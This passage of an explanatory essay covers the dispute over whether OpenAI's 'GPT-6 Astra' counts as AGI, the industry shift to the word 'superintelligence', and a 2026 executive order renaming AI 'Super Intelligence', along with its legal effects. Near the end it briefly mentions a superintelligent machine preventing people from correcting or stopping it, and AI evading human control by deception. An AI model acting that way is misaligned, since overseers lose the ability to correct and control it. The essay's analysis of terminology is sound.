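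Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, responded on the day of the launch in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026). He called the model impressive and was pleased that it wrote down the rules of unfamiliar games as symbols, an approach he has promoted for years. He did not accept the games as proof of AGI, and thought the main unknown was how robust this ability would be in open-ended tasks. He suggested trying Astra on ten tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had bet on at the end of 2024. As far as he knew, no AI had yet managed any of them. The tasks are a good test because both men chose them long before Astra existed.

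Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive abilities. He expected people to find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do that Astra fails at". He is probably right, given how uneven AI systems have been so far. But such a failure would disprove the claim that Astra is AGI only if AGI must match people at everything, and the Charter's definition covers only most valuable work.

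Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation and governance at the University of Sydney, objected to both of OpenAI's definitions. "Economically valuable" depends on what societies choose to pay for, she said, and "generally smarter than humans" leaves open which humans, at what, and with which tools. She does not believe that Astra has achieved AGI, because no definition is stable enough to judge it by. Her objection is strong, but it applies equally to confident claims that Astra is not AGI.

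Two early members of the AGI community were also unconvinced. Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term, told Musser that Astra did nothing he couldn't do, only faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. The first objection is odd, since a machine that could do everything Goertzel can do would surely have human-level intelligence. The lack of creativity is a better reason. Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness says that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet or use vast computing power for simple questions. It would be more compact than a person, have read far less, and reason better. This standard is close to Chollet's idea of efficient learning, but it is well above human level.

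Goldman advised laypeople to look at experts' interests as well as their credentials. The table gives both for the people who commented on Astra or on the systems of its time.

| Speaker | Grounds for authority | Interest | What AGI requires | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greg Brockman | Builder | His company sells Astra | Hard science and everyday office work; the Charter requires outperforming people at most valuable work | Personally thinks it is here |
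| Jensen Huang | Supplier | Sells AI chips | Not stated | It has arrived |
| ARC Prize | Benchmark owner | Wants its tests to remain relevant | Learning any human skill as efficiently as people do | Progress, but no claim of AGI |
| Gary Marcus | Academic critic | Reputation as a sceptic, and a bet | Robust, flexible competence in unfamiliar situations | Unproven |
| Toby Walsh | Academic critic | None obvious | Matching all human cognitive abilities | Very doubtful |
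| Rebecca Johnson | Academic critic | None obvious | Finds no definition stable enough | Not established |
| Ben Goertzel | Populariser of the term | Has a rival AGI project | Creativity, among other things | Not yet |
| Joscha Bach | Early AGI researcher | Works on a different approach | Learning and reasoning well from little data | Today's systems fall short |
| Blaise Agüera y Arcas | Builder at another company | Works for Google | Generality at any level | It arrived years ago |

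The two people who said that AGI had arrived with Astra both had something to sell. But the sceptics have interests too, and Agüera y Arcas's verdict denies a competitor credit for a historic event. Access was also unequal. Marcus complained that enthusiasts saw the model in advance and sceptics did not, and Huxiu found that nearly all the favourable examples came from people with early access or ties to OpenAI. One of them, the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick, said that Astra could work for days on a complex job. His testimony is useful because he tried the model, but he could not say how often it would fail for other people.

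### How much of the dispute is about the word

If everyone in the table had to describe what Astra can and can't do without using the term AGI, Agüera y Arcas and Bach would have little left to dispute. Neither would deny that language models attempt an enormous range of tasks, or that they learn from far more text than any person reads. They draw opposite conclusions because one requires only generality and the other requires efficient learning. Brockman and ARC Prize would agree about the score of 99.9 per cent, which both of their organisations published.

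Other disagreements would remain, and people could investigate them:

- Does Astra do most paid work better than the people who now do it?
- Does its skill in closed games carry over to messy tasks such as the ten in Marcus's bet?
- Are there simple things that a child can do and Astra can't?
- Can it produce original ideas?

There is already some evidence on the last question. For more than a decade, the best proven result was that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by at most 246. Julia Stadlmann recently reduced that bound to 240. OpenAI says that Astra then helped reduce it to 186, and has published the proof. Goertzel could reply that the model had help, or that it recombined known methods, as Quattrociocchi and colleagues said about earlier mathematical results. The argument would then again be partly about the meaning of a word, in this case "creative".

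Better data could change the minds of Brockman, Marcus, Walsh and perhaps Goertzel, because each of their verdicts depends on whether Astra can do a particular thing. It would not resolve the disagreement between Agüera y Arcas and Bach, and Johnson would still want to know which definition the data were for. Most of the public disagreement about whether AGI has arrived is about what the term means, but the factual part is the one that matters to an employer or a government. The question about paid work is the most important for OpenAI's definition, and labour economists are best qualified to answer it, but the table includes none.

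On 28 October, the news site EconoTimes still considered it an open question whether Astra met the economic definition, and noted that OpenAI had reported no GDPval result for the model.

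## From "AGI" to "superintelligence" in companies and government

In September 2026, Greg Brockman welcomed journalists to the "AGI era". Several other AI leaders, including his own chief executive, had been backing away from the term "AGI" for two years, and some of them preferred "superintelligence". By the end of the month, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to use that word, written as "Super Intelligence", for every kind of AI.

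### The companies' new words

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called AGI "an imprecise term that has gathered a lot of sci-fi baggage and hype" and wrote about "powerful AI" instead. He meant a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can use a computer in all the ways a remote worker can, and can work alone for days or weeks on one task. Its owner could run millions of copies, each working roughly 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Amodei thought such a model could arrive as early as 2026 but might take much longer.

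Sam Altman changed his vocabulary more gradually. In January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it" and was beginning to aim for "superintelligence in the true sense of the word". By June he was calling OpenAI "a superintelligence research company". In August, just after releasing GPT-5, he told CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term", because different people and companies define it differently. He added that defining it as doing much of the world's work is also a problem, because the nature of work keeps changing. Julian Togelius had made the same objection earlier that year.

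Other companies put "superintelligence" in their names. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, left in 2024 and announced a new company, Safe Superintelligence, that June. He and his partners wrote that "superintelligence is within reach" and that they would make no other product. Mark Zuckerberg said in January 2024 that Meta wanted to build "general intelligence". In June 2025 he reorganised its AI teams as Meta Superintelligence Labs. A month later he promised everyone a "personal superintelligence" that would help them reach their goals, make things and be better friends, but he didn't say how capable it would have to be.

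Microsoft followed in November 2025, when Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, announced a team to build "humanist superintelligence". He wanted systems that serve people and stay within limits, and expected them to "tend towards the domain specific". One of his examples, a medical superintelligence that could diagnose the full range of diseases at expert level, is close to what most researchers would call very good narrow AI.

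Some companies kept using the term "AGI." Amazon opened an "AGI SF Lab" in December 2024, and Google DeepMind researchers used the term in their March 2026 plan for measuring progress.

### Why they changed

Amodei and Altman both said that "AGI" was too vague, which is a good reason to drop the term but doesn't explain why so many leaders chose "superintelligence" instead. Amodei's replacement is clearer because it names abilities that people could test, though they could argue about which fields are relevant. But Zuckerberg's "personal superintelligence" is vaguer than most definitions of AGI.

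Another explanation is that a company that says it knows how to build AGI needs a more distant goal to keep sounding ambitious, and may also not want people to check whether it has reached AGI. This fits Altman's statements well. In a December 2025 podcast, he suggested that AGI had more or less gone by without changing much, and he proposed reserving "superintelligence" for a system that could do a job such as president of the United States better than any person, even one helped by AI. The explanation fits Sutskever less well. He had helped lead an OpenAI team on controlling superintelligence since 2023, so his new company's name also described what he already worked on.

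Sceptics suspect that companies adopted the new word to attract investors. Safe Superintelligence raised $1 billion less than three months after its launch, when it had about ten employees and no product. Zuckerberg published his letter about personal superintelligence on the day Meta reported its quarterly results, during an expensive campaign to hire researchers from competitors. The timing is weak evidence, though, because AI companies are nearly always raising money, hiring or reporting results. Anthropic also needed billions of dollars, but Amodei switched to a duller phrase.

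OpenAI and Microsoft also had a legal reason to be careful with the term "AGI". When Altman defined AGI in a February 2025 essay, he added a footnote saying he did not mean to interpret the definitions in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. He could write about superintelligence without a disclaimer because no payments were known to depend on it. Suleyman announced his team nine days after the October 2025 agreement freed Microsoft to pursue AGI on its own. The agreement explains the timing, but Microsoft could equally well have called the result AGI.

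None of these explanations covers every company. The vagueness of "AGI" best explains Amodei's choice of term, and the approach of the AGI threshold best explains Altman's. Meta most plausibly wanted to impress investors and recruits, since Zuckerberg's letter gave engineers few concrete goals.

### Renaming AI by executive order

The US government replaced the term "artificial intelligence" rather than "AGI". Trump proposed the change in a speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026. A week later he signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which requires agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" as far as the law permits.

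The order, which Hindustan Times printed in full, applies to the executive branch's letters, websites, reports, public statements, policy papers and other non-statutory documents. Agencies do not have to alter existing regulations, presidential actions, contracts, grants or historical documents. Acts of Congress keep their wording because a president cannot rewrite them. If a weather agency bought a forecasting model in 2024, for example, the contract can still call it AI, but a new web page about the model should call it SI.

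Agencies are also not supposed to "acknowledge the usage" of the old terms in any applicable setting, which is difficult in practice. The web page for the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the order had menu links to "Lead the World in AI" and AI.gov. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes voluntary standards for AI, said it was working to update its communications.

### The same systems under a new name

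Trump's order has an interim definition of super intelligence. It covers "the technologies and systems encompassed by the term 'artificial intelligence'" in an existing federal law. Congress passed that definition in January 2021, and it appears in the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* chapter. It describes a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by people, "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". Such a system uses inputs from machines and people to do three things:

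- perceive its environment
- turn what it perceives into a model by automated analysis
- use the model to work out options for information or action

A spam filter meets this definition, so it is artificial intelligence under the 2021 law and super intelligence under the 2026 order. Its designers give it the objective of keeping junk out of the inbox. It takes in each message, applies a statistical model of which words and senders tend to go with junk, and decides where to put the message. The definition doesn't require it to do anything else, or to do the job as well as a person would.

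The two terms cover the same systems because the order uses the statutory definition unchanged. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"*, a legal commentary, likewise concludes that the order changes the terminology but not the scope of federal law. It expects the early effects on companies to be mainly administrative, though it advises federal contractors who encounter the new term to confirm that their obligations haven't changed.

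### The administration's reasons

Trump's main objection was to the word "artificial". He told the UN that it makes the technology "sound fake", and on the morning he signed the order he said, "We don't want to hear artificial because it's not artificial. It's very powerful." MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reports both remarks and quotes the White House's argument that the new name "conveys the true capabilities of the technologies being developed today", while the old one implies mere imitation or automation.

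Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, also disliked the associations of the word "artificial" and would have preferred "complex information processing". That complaint is a good reason to drop "artificial", but it doesn't justify adding "super". "Machine intelligence" would have avoided suggesting that the intelligence is fake, without implying any particular level of ability.

The argument about capabilities supports "super", at least for the best systems. Trump's order describes frontier systems that increase human ingenuity and open up new work in science and medicine, but its interim definition includes software that does neither. If the name is meant to convey what the newest models can do, it misdescribes most of the systems agencies must now apply it to.

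Hindustan Times reported that the administration also wanted to improve public opinion of AI at a time when many Americans blamed it for higher electricity prices and lost jobs. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 71 per cent of respondents wanted stricter guardrails on AI and 73 per cent said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. The order doesn't mention public opinion, so this motive is an interpretation, but it would explain why the administration thought a more flattering name was worth an executive order.

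Hours before signing the executive order, Trump hosted nearly two dozen technology leaders at the White House to discuss the risks of AI. The Fox Business article *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that technology executives signed a separate "SI" accord that day.

### The deadline for a legal definition

The borrowed definition was supposed to be temporary. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to propose legislation defining super intelligence in federal law. Kratsios had to say whether the new definition should modify, expand or replace the statutory definition of AI, list the other laws that would need matching changes, and recommend any further presidential action.

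No proposal appears to have become public by early December. Kratsios may still have met the deadline, because he only had to submit the proposal to the president. Congress would have to pass it for it to become law, although Trump could replace the interim definition within the executive branch by issuing another order.

Trump also decided who would count as an expert for this purpose. Kratsios studied politics at university and has since worked in technology investment, in government and at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers. The order told him to consult the heads of other agencies as he saw fit, but did not require him to consult AI researchers, psychologists or economists, or to publish a draft for them to criticise. A government may reasonably choose its own legal terms, but a definition meant to reflect what frontier systems can do also needs people who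 know how to measure those abilities.

His task was awkward because Trump wanted a definition that reflected the capabilities described at the start of the order. If Kratsios followed that instruction closely, he would have to exclude spam filters. If Congress then replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout federal law, an agency that must report on its use of AI might no longer have to report a simple program that scores job applicants, because the program opens up no new forms of creativity. If Kratsios kept the broad definition instead, the laws would still cover the same systems, but the new name would imply abilities that most of them lack.

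The Mondaq commentary says the administration may expand the 2021 definition to include frontier technologies. The definition already mostly covers them, since a chatbot also makes predictions and recommendations for objectives that people set. More usefully, the commentary warns that many contract terms, grant rules and reporting duties rely on the definition, so any change to it would affect much more than the name.

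### California keeps the old name

The day after Trump signed his order, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed one requiring state agencies to keep using the terms "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI", whatever term the federal government uses, unless the law requires otherwise. Hindustan Times' *California Governor Gavin Newsom keeps ‘artificial intelligence’ name unchanged* gives the text. In the preamble, Newsom accuses the federal government of failing to act on well-documented risks and says that renaming a thing cannot distract "a person of normal intelligence" from that failure.

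The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) announced that the order would "actually define *artificial intelligence*". The order, much of which is a joke at Trump's expense, settles what state agencies call the technology but doesn't specify which systems count.

But it does have a practical use. On the same day, Newsom signed laws that, among other things, stop employers from relying only on AI when they dismiss someone and require them to disclose when an AI system has caused a mass layoff. An employer covered by these laws who also deals with federal agencies will now see two names for the same software. If Congress adopts a new definition, the names may come to cover different software, and the employer will have to work out which rules apply to which programs.

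### Pressure on companies to adopt the term

Trump can tell federal employees what to call AI, but he has less power over everyone else. In October, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’*, he wrote that the White House considered anyone who said "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY!" The article adds that the new term had failed to find acceptance. On 28 November, annoyed that a Fox News host had used the old term, he announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what listed companies tell investors, would soon make the new one mandatory.

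*Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, says the SEC could issue guidance, or its staff could question companies that used the old term in their filings. To impose a binding rule, the SEC would probably have to go through a formal process and weigh what switching terms would cost companies. Companies might also sue, because the First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech. Neither the White House nor the SEC immediately gave details.

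The SEC has authority over such terms because misleading language can harm investors, and that reason better supports keeping the old name. A retailer that told its shareholders it used super intelligence to manage stock would probably give many of them an exaggerated idea of its software. Newsroom America's *SEC Chief Accountant Kurt Hohl Addresses Responsible Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that on 3 December the SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, published a statement whose title refers to the "Responsible Use of Super Intelligence in Financial Reporting", with the subtitle "The Guiding Principles Still Hold". The SEC had therefore begun to use the term itself, but that does not amount to requiring companies to use it.

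It was unclear how far technology companies would go along with the change. Elon Musk corrected himself from "AI" to "SI" at a White House event, but the administration had asked for the new word, so his correction there is poor evidence of how he or other executives talk elsewhere.

### What Bostrom meant by superintelligence

In *'Super Intelligence'*, Defense One's explainer on the rebrand, Croxton (2026) describes the new name as "an existing term of art". Nick Bostrom did the most to establish its meaning. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he defined it as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest". In an earlier version of the definition, he included scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among the areas where it must outperform humans. He didn't require it to be conscious or to run on any particular hardware.

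Bostrom distinguished three ways a machine could be superintelligent. It could think as people do but much faster, finishing a year's research in an afternoon. It could consist of many smaller minds that together achieved far more than any existing organisation. Or it could think better than people do, as people think better than chimpanzees. Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter" combines the first two, and his requirement that each copy be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner partly meets the third.

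Any form of superintelligence must be both very general and far more capable than the best people. The table applies Bostrom's definition and Trump's interim definition to five kinds of system.

| System | Super intelligence under Trump's order? | Superintelligence in Bostrom's sense? |
|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | Yes | No |
| Chess program that beats every person | Yes | No, because it can only play chess |
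| System that diagnoses disease better than any doctor | Yes | No, because it works in one field |
| Chatbot that answers most questions as well as a good graduate | Yes | No, because it isn't far above the best people |
| Machine that far outperforms the best people in practically every field | Yes | Yes |

Suleyman would call the third system a medical superintelligence, so one company already uses the word more loosely than Bostrom does. Suleyman still reserves it for exceptional ability. The order's definition has no such requirement, so it covers even a bad spam filter.

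Bostrom also needed the high standard for his argument. He feared that a machine far better than people at research, strategy and persuasion could prevent them from correcting or stopping it. That fear doesn't apply to a program that can only sort email, however well. Tech Times UK's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Rebrand Creates A Bigger AI Problem* (2026) makes the basic objection in its headline that the term already means something else.

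### What warnings and laws lose

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published a statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and the public strongly supported building it. The institute meant AI that would significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Under the federal definition, the same statement would call for a ban on spam filters, fraud detectors and film recommendations.

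Careful readers would not make that mistake, because the institute explained what it meant. People can usually work out from context which meaning of an ambiguous word applies. But most people see a warning only in a headline or a short clip, without the explanation. If an official says that super intelligence might escape human control, they can't tell whether he means a machine that nobody has built or the software their bank already uses.

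The ambiguity can also make bad reassurances sound good. Consider this argument:

1. Americans already use super intelligence safely every day.
2. So people who warn about superintelligence are exaggerating.

The premise is plausible in the federal sense, since millions of people use spam filters and navigation apps without being harmed. But the conclusion is about the kind of machine Bostrom describes, and the safety of a navigation app is hardly evidence that such a machine would be safe. A speaker with only one word for both kinds of system could make this mistake honestly.

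In his 2016 poll, Oren Etzioni gave respondents Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. A new forecasting poll without a definition could now collect answers about different things, with some respondents predicting a distant machine and others saying that the government already uses superintelligence. This ambiguity has also made it harder to follow Helen Toner's advice to use "superintelligence" for AI much better than today's.

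Unclear terms cause less confusion in laws than in speeches, because laws usually define their terms and courts apply the definition rather than the everyday meaning. But someone still has to write the definition, and proposals often use the word before anyone has defined it. In 2023 Altman, Brockman and Sutskever suggested an international agency to inspect "superintelligence efforts". They wanted it to leave less capable systems alone, and readers could tell roughly from the word where the line would be. Under the federal meaning, a proposal to license super intelligence would cover nearly all AI unless the legislator added a capability threshold separately.

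President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025, shows one way of doing that. It took its general definition of AI from the same law as Trump's and used a separate term, "dual-use foundation model", for systems that might be especially dangerous. These were models with at least tens of billions of parameters, trained on broad data and useful in many contexts, that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The examples recorded in the U.S. Code included helping non-experts make biological weapons, finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems, and evading human control by deception. The term is ugly, but an official applying it would know what to test for, and it would not cover ordinary software such as spam filters.
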